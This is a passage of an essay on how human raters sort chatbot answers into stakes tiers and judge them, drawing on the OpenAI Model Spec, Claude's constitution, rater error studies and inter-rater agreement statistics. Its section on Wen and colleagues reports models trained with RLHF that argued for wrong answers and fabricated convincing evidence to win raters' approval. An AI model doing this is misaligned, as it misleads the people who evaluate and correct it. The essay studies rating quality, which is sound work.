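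OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is the same for every subject, but it doesn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one before it, which can depend on the stakes. The values below are invented, and both columns follow OpenAI's order.

| Outcome | Film question | Drug question |
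|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged and right | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −0.5 | −8 |
| Confident and wrong | −1 | −19 |

If q is the chance of being right, a confident answer about the film scores q − (1 − q) on average, and a hedged one scores 0.8q − 0.5(1 − q). The model should therefore answer confidently when q is above 71%, hedge when it is between 38% and 71%, and not answer when it is lower. For the drug question, the same calculation shows that the model should answer confidently above 98%, hedge between 91% and 98%, and not answer below 91%. A rater who knows only how the outcomes rank from best to worst cannot work out these thresholds.

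Under a third rule, on physical danger, OpenAI wanted the model to avoid advice that could lead to immediate injury if it were wrong, and neither users nor developers could override this. One example is a gas leak in a kitchen, which a list limited to law, medicine and finance would not cover. The approved answer suggests leaving at once and calling the emergency services or the gas provider. The rejected answer suggests unplugging the stove and, if that fails, trying the main valve in the basement.

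Two of the examples for this rule show that the same wording can be acceptable in one case and a violation in another. A person on a video call asks how to use a chainsaw. The model assumes the person is a beginner and recommends "consulting professional guidance to ensure you handle this tool safely". OpenAI approved that answer. Another person asks whether they are chopping vegetables correctly, and the model gives the same recommendation verbatim. Here it was a violation, because the model should have pointed out the person's loose grip on the knife.

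### The October 2026 edition

OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

Much of the new language concerns the details of individual cases. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following professional norms. OpenAI also added guidance on using earlier conversations and memories to understand what a user wants. Such context can also reveal stakes. If a user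 has mentioned taking blood thinners, for example, the model can detect that a casual question about ibuprofen is riskier than it looks.

The edition is still largely a set of adjustable rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most are defaults users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

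The 2025 edition of the Spec separated "misaligned goals", where the model pursues the wrong objective, from "execution errors", such as giving an incorrect medication dose. Mowshowitz noted that the new edition groups both under failures that originate with the model. He would have kept them separate, which seems right for stakes rules. Using better sources and being more open about uncertainty can reduce the harm from a misremembered dose, but they do little about a model pursuing the wrong goal.

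Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples teach little about hard cases because several considerations all support the same answer. This is a serious weakness in a standard that relies on judgement. The chainsaw and kitchen knife examples are useful because the same sentence is right in one case and wrong in the other.

### Whether raters use the Model Spec

OpenAI's pages show that it meant raters to use the Model Spec, but they don't establish that raters use it now. When OpenAI released the first edition, it wrote in *Introducing the Model Spec* that "we intend to use the Model Spec as guidelines for researchers and AI trainers" working on reinforcement learning.

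This was a plan, and OpenAI had not yet used the Spec in that form, although it had based parts of it on existing documentation, according to RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning*. Willison (2024) wrote in *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition* that OpenAI might later use the document directly to help train models.

By March 2026, OpenAI was describing the Spec differently, calling it a target to "train toward" and "evaluate against" in an essay on its approach to the document. OpenAI named employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers as the intended readers and did not mention raters. It deliberately left out training details because these can change while the desired behaviour stays the same.

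OpenAI described much of the writing of the Spec as translation, in which staff simplify and organise existing work on behaviour and safety policy. Rating instructions could therefore be a source for the Spec as well as being derived from it. Either way, the published Spec is weak evidence of the instructions raters receive for comparing answers on topics such as ibuprofen.

Frequent revision adds to the uncertainty. According to *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" two months before the October rewrite. Unless the company updates its rating instructions as often, raters will apply an older standard than the published one.

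### Judgement in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on case-by-case judgement than any of the other documents do. It has no general tier for medicine or law. Claude should weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm would be, how many people it would affect, and whether the person taking the risk has consented to it. Anthropic holds that unhelpful answers have downsides too, so Claude needs a reason to be cautious. The constitution still contains a few absolute prohibitions, mainly against contributing to catastrophic harm.

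Anthropic's argument against rigid rules resembles the worry of Ouyang and colleagues about over-generalised refusals. Anthropic fears that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does not serve the user, would learn the broader lesson that protecting itself matters more than meeting the user's needs.

Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution with the Model Spec's rules of action. The difference also affects who judges the stakes. Anthropic uses Claude to rank possible answers by the constitution, so a model can judge the stakes, as InstructGPT's contractors did by looking at the domain.

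### Tiers by topic and tiers by likely harm

The table compares the rules by what triggers them, what they change and who applies them.

| Document | Trigger | What changes | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT evaluation instructions | Task seems to be in a high-stakes domain | Extra helpfulness no longer excuses a slight loss of truthfulness or harmlessness | Contractors |
| Sparrow's rules | Medical, legal or financial advice | Specific advice breaks the rule | Raters |
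| Llama 2 safety guidelines | "Unqualified advice" | Immediate danger and risks come first | Raters |
| Meta's contractor instructions | Sensitivity of the prompt | Reject, or proceed carefully | Contractors |
| Meta's content risk standards | Legal, health or financial advice | No definitive recommendations | Staff and contractors |
| Model Spec (2025), regulated advice | Sensitive or important topics | Information and a disclaimer, without definitive advice | The model |
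| Model Spec (2025), uncertainty | Harm from relying on a wrong answer | More explicit uncertainty | The model |
| Claude's constitution | Likely harm in the particular case | Depends on the costs and benefits | Claude |

Medicine, law and money recur in the topic-based rules, but the companies agree much less about what to do with questions on those subjects. Only the InstructGPT instructions give accuracy more weight for them.

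A topic tier is easy to teach. A new rater can learn in minutes that questions about medicines belong in it, and a supervisor can check the classification without knowing who asked or why. OpenAI argues similarly for explicit rules in general. Because a model has access only to the current interaction and rarely to the user's full situation, a specific rule can replace many judgement calls and reduce variation between similar prompts. The same applies to a rater, who usually knows even less about the user.

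Setting the standard by topic misclassifies many questions. Suppose 30 of every 100 medical questions could lead to real harm if answered wrongly. A topic tier applies the strict standard to all 100, so it catches all 30 dangerous questions but is needlessly strict with the other 70. If raters instead judge each question by its likely harm and are right 80% of the time, they catch 24 of the dangerous questions, miss 6, and are needlessly strict with 14 harmless ones.

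Judging each case reduces the errors from 70 to 20, but 6 of those 20 are misses, which are more serious than needless restrictions. If a miss does harm m and a needless restriction does harm c, the topic tier is better when 70c is less than 6m + 14c, or when a miss is more than about nine times as harmful as a needless restriction. That may well be true for questions about overdoses, but it almost certainly isn't for questions about toothbrushes.

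This calculation makes the topic tier look better than it is, because it counts only medical questions. A list of subjects also misses dangerous situations outside those subjects, such as the gas leak, the chainsaw or a packing list for a winter climb. A longer list would catch more of these but would also include many more harmless questions, since most people who ask about gas or packing are in no danger.

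Judging by likely harm fits the purpose of having tiers, but it is harder for raters, who have to imagine who is asking and what that person will do with the answer. Two sensible raters can imagine different users, and a supervisor cannot settle their disagreement by checking a simple fact, such as the question's subject.

OpenAI concedes that explicit rules will never capture everything that matters. It expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on broader skills, such as communicating uncertainty well. That supports relying more on judgement, but it doesn't remove the need for a starting point when the facts are missing.

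The most workable design is probably one where the topic sets the default tier and a task can then move up or down according to its likely harm. Google similarly turned its own list of subjects into a test of harm in 2022. Medical questions would start in the strict tier, but a question about the history of aspirin would move out of it, and a question about a gas leak would move into it even though the subject isn't on the list. Raters would need examples that keep the subject fixed and change only the harm, such as a question about when paracetamol was first sold and one about how much of it a toddler can safely take.

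## How a rater places a task in a tier and judges the answer

Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that their two-year-old, who weighs 12 kg, has a fever and that the only paracetamol syrup in the house is their eight-year-old's. A few messages later, the parent asks how much to give. Answer A is a neat list that recommends 7.5 ml, describes warning signs and says to call a doctor if the fever lasts. Answer B says in two plain sentences that the older child's syrup is about twice as strong as the infant kind, which the parent should buy instead.

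In Britain, the standard dose for a two-year-old is 7.5 ml of infant syrup, which contains 120 mg of paracetamol per 5 ml. The syrup for children over six contains 250 mg in the same volume. Following Answer A would therefore give the child 375 mg instead of 180 mg. A rater should prefer Answer B, but can make a mistake at any of six steps.

### From the prompt to the score

First, the rater has to read closely enough to notice whose syrup it is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA collected to train reward models. Its conversations average about 2,600 characters and its answers about 1,700. At an ordinary pace, reading a conversation and two answers of that length takes about four minutes, not counting time to check anything.

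Next, the rater decides how high the stakes are. A question that mentions a feverish toddler and a medicine is easy to recognise as high-stakes, but some dangerous questions look ordinary. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) mentions an error about types of cheese in an answer on what to eat during pregnancy. The error seemed non-medical, but some soft cheeses can carry listeria, which can kill an unborn child. A rater who doesn't know this has no reason to apply the strict standard.

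After choosing the medical tier, the rater must remember what it requires. This is harder when the manual is as long as Google's, or when it keeps changing, as OpenAI's instructions did during the InstructGPT project. A busy rater may instead use a rule of thumb, such as "a medical answer should mention a doctor", which Answer A satisfies.

Checking the answer takes time, sources and enough knowledge to look up the right thing. NVIDIA's raters could search the web but could not use language models. A rater who searches for the paracetamol dose for a two-year-old will find 7.5 ml on a reliable website and conclude that answer A is correct, even though that dose is for a different bottle.

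The rater then weighs the faults. A rater who notices the difference in strength may still think it minor compared with answer A's useful list of warning signs. To recognise how serious it is, the rater needs to know that repeated double doses of paracetamol can damage the liver.

Finally, the rater records a score, but the scoring system can lose what the rater noticed. NVIDIA's raters could mark either answer as slightly better, better or much better, or declare neither valid, and they added a sentence or two of explanation. Three to five people rated each comparison, and the researchers kept the three scores that agreed most closely. If four raters prefer answer A and a nurse strongly prefers answer B because of the syrup, this method discards the nurse's score.

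The researchers also discarded any comparison in which even one rater had declared neither answer valid. This keeps some bad answers from being labeled as winners in the training data. But it also prevents the reward model from learning from the clearest cases in which both answers fail the quality bar.

### The wrong tier and the wrong judgement

Putting a question in the wrong tier has different effects from misjudging an answer in the right one. A rater who treats the cheese question as ordinary may notice an error in the answer but excuse it as trivial. If many raters do this, the trained model learns to answer dangerous questions carelessly when they look harmless. If raters instead put the history of aspirin in the strict tier, users lose some good answers.

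A rater who puts the syrup question in the right tier but doesn't notice the wrong dose in answer A rewards it for its tidy layout and its advice to call a doctor. Training on such ratings encourages the model to look careful on the questions where accuracy matters most. The company may not notice, because its records will show raters correctly identifying medical questions and choosing careful-looking answers. A supervisor can find a misplaced question by reading the prompt, but has to check the answer again to find a missed overdose.

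Which mistake matters more depends on how often each occurs. Suppose 100 answers each contain a dangerous error. Raters recognise the stakes in 80% of cases and notice the error in 20%, and they penalise the answer properly only if they do both. If recognising the stakes and noticing the error are independent, raters penalise 16 of the 100 answers. Sorting every task into the right tier would raise that to only 20, whereas noticing 60% of the errors, with no change in sorting, would raise it to 48. The 20% is close to what Cecil and Freedman found, but the 80% is invented.

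### How many errors raters catch

Cecil and Freedman collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, including 140 for which they had told the model to insert an error. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers rated each answer as a whole, then went through it section by section. GPT-5 also looked for errors. Where the raters disagreed with one another or with GPT-5, medical experts and fact-checkers separately decided whether the section contained an error.

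A single rater caught only about a fifth of the errors. Despite their training, the medical professionals caught a smaller share than the other raters, possibly because the researchers asked only the students and AI researchers to find at least one source.

The figure is a little unfair to the raters, because the experts and fact-checkers sometimes counted faults, such as bad citations, that the raters had not been asked to look for. But many of the missed errors were serious. In 35% of their first judgements on the disputed sections, the medical experts found a major error.

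Ratings of whole answers hid many of these errors. Most of the longer answers with the highest possible overall rating had an error in at least one section. Preference comparisons are also judgements of whole answers, so they probably hide errors in the same way.

Confident writing makes errors harder to see. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some answers authoritative and others cautious. Crowdworkers then checked the answers for seven kinds of error, including factual ones, and the researchers checked a sample. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

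| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the reverse order of their accuracy, finding the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, which contained the most. The researchers' percentages are rough because they checked only about 60 answers in each style and knew what they were testing for. But a vague question is unlikely to explain the gap, since the crowdworkers' instructions told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia.

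The raters probably had too little time to check properly. Hosking and colleagues paid them £0.60 to check each pair of answers, and median earnings were more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes.

A separate group of raters gave the answers an overall score by whatever criteria they thought important. In a first experiment without the styles, refusing a reasonable request lowered this score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In the second experiment, more assertive answers tended to score higher, though this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

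These raters had no instructions about stakes. Instructions to favor caution in a medical tier would counter their preference for confident answers and might lead them to prefer hedged ones. That could help if hedged answers are more accurate, as they were in this study. Hosking and colleagues thought the cautious answers were more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Answer A is also cautious, but it gives a wrong dose along with its warnings.

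Laypeople also find inaccurate medical answers convincing. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), participants read answers to real patients' questions without being told who had written them. They judged 81% of the doctors' answers valid, along with 95% of the AI answers that physicians had rated as accurate and 87% of the AI answers with low accuracy ratings. The difference between 81% and 87% was not statistically significant.

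The AI answers came from GPT-3, an old model, and some in the low-accuracy group were doubtful rather than plainly wrong. The participants also imagined themselves as patients and had no guideline to follow. Still, a rater without medical training who judges an answer by whether it seems right is in much the same position.

### Judging an answer in three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested raters under strict time limits in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first test, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was right. They saw which answer a model chose and its argument for that choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take about 15 minutes to read. In the second test, ten engineering and computer science students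 had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it.

RLHF made people more likely to approve the models' wrong answers. For questions about the passages, the approval rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models' accuracy barely improved. After training, they argued more consistently for wrong answers and fabricated more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs often passed the few simple tests that the students ran.

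Other researchers later examined the code and found serious problems with the training. In the passage task, the code showed the model only the first 482 tokens of each passage and showed the reward model none of it. The model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, so sounding persuasive was almost the only way to score well.

The critics reran one version of the experiment with full passages, a newer model and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose to about 70%, from near 50% in the original. They did not repeat the tests on people or rerun the programming task, in which the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. The original team replied that such cuts are common in practice, and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read it.

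The criticism greatly weakens the evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But it does not affect the results from before RLHF, when people's verdicts on the passage questions were already wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Three minutes was too short to check the answers reliably, even when the model had not learned to persuade people.

### Who does the rating

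A rater who cannot judge an answer needs to be able to pass it to someone who can. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* recounts a December 2024 TechCrunch report about workers at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, who rate answers from Google's Gemini models. They could skip prompts far outside their expertise, such as a specialised question about cardiology, until Google withdrew the option.

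Under the old rule, raters had to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)", according to Android Authority. Under the new one, they had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand". In the syrup example, a rater might understand everything except the strength of the syrup and give answer A full marks for the rest. Even under the old rule, a rater might not have thought to skip the dose question, because it looks easy and the rule's examples were difficult subjects rather than dangerous ones.

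Raters have long complained about low pay and time pressure. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarised a Bloomberg investigation into the people who rated answers from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. Some earned as little as $14 an hour and had to review answers very quickly.

In April 2025, GlobalLogic workers released a letter demanding fairer pay and more job security, according to The Nation (2025). An organiser who worked with them estimated that Google might rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites media reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic had fired workers who were improving Gemini and Google's AI search features. People with insecure jobs may hesitate to spend ten extra minutes on an answer or admit that they can't judge it. When experienced raters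 leave, they also take their knowledge of difficult cases with them.

### Experts, fact-checkers and AI judges

Some projects recruit raters with relevant qualifications. Wang and colleagues required a degree in a relevant subject for science and mathematics tasks, and experience as a software engineer for coding. They had no separate group for medicine, law or finance. Expertise helps a rater recognise a dangerous dose, but the results from Cecil and Freedman suggest it isn't enough if the expert reads quickly and relies on memory. In 12% of their first judgements, even the medical experts who settled the disputes said they needed to do more research.

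Knowing who wrote an answer may also bias experts. Shekar and colleagues found that three physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them less accurate than the doctors' answers, while six others who did not know the source rated the two about equally. Some of the difference may come from using different physicians, but hiding the source is an easy precaution.

AI judges can find errors that people miss. In Cecil and Freedman's test, GPT-5 caught 71% of the errors according to the medical experts' decisions and 80% according to the fact-checkers'. These figures overstate its performance, because its own suggestions had helped determine which sections the experts examined. New runs of GPT-5 still caught 67% and 74%. But GPT-5 also missed errors that people had found, so people and GPT-5 find more errors together than either does alone.

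Of the sections that several raters judged, they unanimously found an error in only six. Before the extra review, only 2% of GPT-5's warnings appeared correct when measured against the sections on which all the raters agreed. After the medical experts and fact-checkers reviewed the disputed sections, 90% appeared correct. A company that tests an automatic checker against its raters' initial judgments could therefore reject a good one.

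AI judges have weaknesses too. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compared an AI judge with six medical experts, each of whom marked 200 answers as right or wrong. The judge relied more than the experts did on how closely an answer's wording matched the reference answer, and it often missed errors that depended on context. Such a judge could easily approve 7.5 ml for the toddler because it matches the published dose.

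The 2025 models tested in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) also fell short of human experts on specialist rating tasks when compared with experts' carefully considered labels, although several models discussing a case did better than one alone. GPT-5 did much better when compared with a single rater's first pass, which is what most training data contains.

Another remedy is to ask separate questions about stakes and quality. A form could ask how much harm a wrong answer might do, then whether each factual claim is correct, and only then which answer is better. The company could then tell whether a bad rating came from the wrong tier or a missed error. Hosking and colleagues found that people who first checked for specific errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely, though the study did not test a question about stakes. Checking first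 makes raters give more weight to the errors they find, but they can still miss some. The crowdworkers flagged factual errors in only 2.2% of the authoritative answers, even though they were asked directly about factual accuracy.

The most promising use of a stakes question may be to decide who checks the answer. Cecil and Freedman paid their medical experts $130 an hour. At that rate, a 15-minute check costs $32.50, while three minutes of a $14-an-hour rater's time costs $0.70. Sending every answer to a doctor would multiply the cost by about 46. If only 5% of answers went to a doctor, the average cost would be about $2.29, or just over three times as much. Raters would only have to recognise the dangerous questions, and a doctor with the time and knowledge to notice the wrong syrup would check their answers.

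## How far raters agree on stakes and severity

Sending only the dangerous questions to a doctor works if different raters pick out the same questions. Otherwise, a question's tier depends on who read it. Published figures for agreement on severity and safety range from weak to nearly perfect, and much of the variation comes from differences in what researchers asked and how they calculated agreement.

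### Why 94% agreement can be poor

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that two raters label the same way. It looks high whenever high-stakes items are rare. Suppose two raters read the same 1,000 questions and each flags 50 of them as high-stakes.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| A does not flag | 30 | 920 | 950 |
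| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The raters agree on 940 questions, or 94%, but 920 of those are questions that neither flagged. Of the 50 that A flagged, B flagged only 20, or 40%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If both raters flagged 5% of questions at random, they would both flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% and both pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. They would therefore agree 90.5% of the time without reading anything. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the raters actually cover:

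κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each rater had flagged half the questions and they still agreed on 94%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.88.

The same thing happens with real labels. *MME-Safety* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images as well as text, compared GPT-4o's labels with the majority votes of human annotators. The two agreed on the severity of harm for 93.89% of items, almost exactly as often as raters A and B, yet kappa was 0.901. Those two figures imply that chance agreement was only about 38%, which is low because the items were spread over several severity levels. Agreement on whether an answer was relevant was also high, but kappa was only 0.630 because most answers were relevant.

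Kappa can mislead in the other direction when the cases raters look for are extremely rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose two raters are each right about 99% of messages, whether or not the signs are there, and make their mistakes independently. In a million messages, each finds 99 of the 100 real cases but also raises about 10,000 false alarms. They agree on 98% of messages, but their kappa is only about 0.01. It is this low even though neither rater is careless, because nearly all their flags are false alarms, which rarely fall on the same messages.

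Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.93 for raters A and B. Agreement on the same labels can therefore look poor or excellent depending on the formula. For a tier, the plain 40% is more useful than either statistic because it estimates how often a second rater would confirm the first one's flag.

### Agreement on severity levels

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset of 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with three levels of severity for unsafe answers. Minor harm is brief, affects individuals and needs no outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law, can seriously hurt individuals or have limited effects on groups, and calls for professional or government intervention. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, and recovery requires national or international resources.

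These levels mostly measure how far the harm spreads. Long-term depression that could lead one person to suicide is moderate on this scale, and a double dose of paracetamol that damages one toddler's liver presumably is too. Even perfect agreement between raters on these levels could give a chatbot company little help in deciding which medical answers need the strictest checking.

Ji and colleagues compared crowdworkers, quality controllers, project managers, researchers and GPT-4 in pairs, and each pair agreed 82% to 88% of the time. These percentages are not corrected for chance, and they combine severity with the other safety labels. The judgements were also not independent, because annotators saw GPT-4's recommended label and analysis before deciding. Ji and colleagues added this step because people had been inconsistent in an earlier project even after extensive training. Two unsure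 annotators may both accept GPT-4's label, which raises agreement whether or not the label is right.

The quality checks could also miss errors on rare items. Human inspectors sampled 10% of a batch and required at least 85% of the sample to be right. Suppose 5% of the answers in a batch are severe and the annotators mark them all as moderate. If everything else is correct, the batch scores about 95% and passes.

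Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on the finished labels. It correctly identified 85% of the moderate cases, but only 64% of the severe ones and 47% of the minor ones. The classifier itself may have caused some of these errors, but inconsistent labels would produce the same pattern. A company that used this classifier to treat severe cases differently would miss more than a third of them.

### When clinicians judge the answers

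OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 model answers in difficult conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. The reviewers agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability.

OpenAI doesn't report kappa, and the agreement percentages are consistent with a wide range of values. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if the clinicians judged half the answers undesirable, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if they judged a fifth undesirable.

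The subject had already put the conversations in the high-stakes tier, so the clinicians were disagreeing about how good an answer had to be. Professionals who know that a conversation is high-stakes can still differ on about a quarter of the answers. OpenAI chose hard cases, though, and agreement on routine ones would probably be higher.

### What detailed instructions can achieve

People agreed most in a test of a much narrower fault. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) studied answers that comfort users without helping them. If a user has lost a job and has two months of savings, such an answer might suggest reaching out to friends without mentioning unemployment benefit.

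Two outside raters recruited online scored 191 answers on three scales from 0 to 3. Kappa was 0.89 for whether the answer advanced the user's goal, 0.89 for whether it acknowledged real-world constraints, and 0.79 for how severely it replaced help with comfort.

The instructions had raters judge severity by imagining the reply with every purely supportive sentence deleted. If what remained was a complete reply, they scored it 0 or 1. They scored it 2 if the remainder was noticeably thin and 3 if almost nothing was left. Although this gave raters something to check in the text, severity had the lowest agreement of the three scales.

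These are weighted kappas, which count a disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap between 0 and 3 counts nine times as much as a gap between 1 and 2. That is sensible for a scale, but it understates disagreement across a cutoff. Ariel and Laban count an answer as displaced when its average score is 2 or more, so a disagreement between 1 and 2 can decide whether the answer counts as displaced, while one between 2 and 3 cannot.

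High agreement on this task is weak evidence that raters would agree on danger. The answer that recommends 7.5 ml of the older child's syrup is still a complete reply with its reassuring sentences deleted, so two raters could agree on a perfect score for an overdose. Ariel and Laban state that their benchmark does not establish whether advice is correct or safe.

The study also had no comparison group with vaguer instructions, so it cannot show how much the detailed ones contributed. In a separate test with 80 answers, kappa for the same severity scale fell to 0.60, and kappa for how far an answer validated the user was only 0.31. Only 6 of the 80 answers counted as displaced, and that rarity may explain part of the fall in the severity figure. These results suggest that clear instructions can bring strangers to agree about what a text says, but whether advice would hurt someone often depends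 on facts the text doesn't include.

### Why raters disagree

Vague rules are one cause of disagreement between raters. *CourtGuard* (2026) relabelled answers from PKU-SafeRLHF under a different safety rubric. The labels that changed were mainly for borderline answers, which gave facts in a neutral tone that someone could use to do harm. Two raters who interpret a vague rule differently will disagree over the same cases, and better examples of borderline answers should reduce the disagreement.

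When raters disagree because they know different things, as with the question about cheese during pregnancy, a reliable source or a specialist will help. Rewriting the definition of "high-stakes" won't help a rater who has never heard of listeria.

Values and experience also divide raters. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of Black raters. Looking up a fact would not resolve this disagreement, and the history of racist violence in the United States gives some raters a reason to see a threat that others miss.

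Such gaps are usually much smaller. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to grade the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images on a five-point scale. Reliability was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the researchers had deliberately favoured images that divided earlier raters. The probability that a Black rater gave the higher score when compared with a White rater was 0.57, and the probability for a woman compared with a man was 0.55. Both would be 0.5 if the groups did not differ, so most of the disagreement was among people of the same group.

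People can also agree on what is harmful but use the rating scale differently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) compared the same image scores with verdicts from raters trained on written safety guidelines. East Asian raters separated violations from acceptable images about as well as other groups did. But as their scores rose from 1 to 3 on a scale of 0 to 4, the chance that an image broke the guidelines did not consistently rise. If a company drew a tier boundary at 2, these raters' scores would be little help in deciding which side an image belonged on.

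Finally, some raters are careless. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), whose *DICES Dataset* supplied the lynching-tree ratings, dropped 19 of 123 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label or finishing suspiciously fast. In the wider set of ratings that Homan and colleagues analysed, the researchers also treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as a warning sign, but they inspected each flagged rater's answers before removing anyone. Filtering on disagreement alone would remove people who sincerely hold minority views along with careless raters. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere belief from noise needs more work.

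A company can get some idea of why raters disagree by asking them to label the same items again. Careless raters will often contradict their own earlier labels. Others will change their minds after reading a clearer rule or a reliable source. Raters who still disagree after reading both, and can explain why, probably hold different values.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Whether a company should try to remove a disagreement depends on why it consults raters at all. Coyne describes three possible roles.

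One role is extension, in which raters apply the designers' judgment on their behalf, as InstructGPT's raters did. If a rater's answer differs from what the designers would have said, it is an error and the designers can overrule it. When OpenAI screened applicants for this work, it counted it against them if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Screening like this raises agreement among the raters who remain, so a high kappa in such a pool is partly a result of how the raters were selected.

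Raters can instead supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. A company should look for expertise on questions of fact, but to learn what a community believes, it needs a representative sample of that community or people who know it well.

Raters with authority help decide how the system should behave, and their decision counts because of whom they represent. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". They need to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the company has to accept their decision even when it disagrees.

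Agreement between raters is a sign of quality when a question has one right answer, whether the designers or the facts determine it. When raters represent a divided public, a high kappa is a reason for suspicion, because a representative sample would be divided too. Coyne advises against using agreement to validate ratings in that case.

Whether a drug dose is safe is a question of fact, and raters' labels are evidence about it. If six raters approve the dose of the older child's syrup and four reject it, the six are wrong, and the split does not make the answer 60% safe. A company loses nothing by correcting the six labels.

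Stakes are harder to rate on political topics. Suppose a user asks for the best arguments for banning religious symbols in schools, and ten raters grade the stakes from 0 to 4. Five see an ordinary policy debate and give 0, while five fear harm to a religious minority and give 4. The average is 2, the same as if all ten had considered the question moderately risky. The company would then apply a medium level of caution that none of the raters thought was right, and it would lose the record of their disagreement.

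Coyne goes further and argues that authority should decide whether a model says who won the 2020 US election or refuses to answer. Coyne accepts that there is a fact of the matter, but argues that the decision to refuse needs democratic input. That seems to give voters too much power over a factual question. It would be safer to separate whether the named winner is correct, which is a matter of evidence, from how much care and context the topic needs, which people can reasonably dispute.

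Ordinary rating contractors are also poorly suited to deciding which stakes tier a topic belongs in. They are rarely a representative sample, and if a company selects them for agreement with its staff, they lack the independence that would give them authority. Coyne calls it "flatly inconsistent" to select raters this way and still treat them as an authority. Disagreement among them is still a useful sign that a topic is contested, but the company may have to set the tier itself and take responsibility for it.

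Medicine also involves value judgements, such as how much helpfulness to give up for a small reduction in risk. These differ from factual questions, such as how often a double dose injures a child. Coyne therefore recommends splitting ratings into separate questions, with raters and rules suited to each.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) offers some support for rating helpfulness and safety separately. Crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. With two answers to choose from, chance agreement is about 50%, so these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23. Someone still has to decide how much each separate judgement should count.

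### How votes and adjudicators move the boundary

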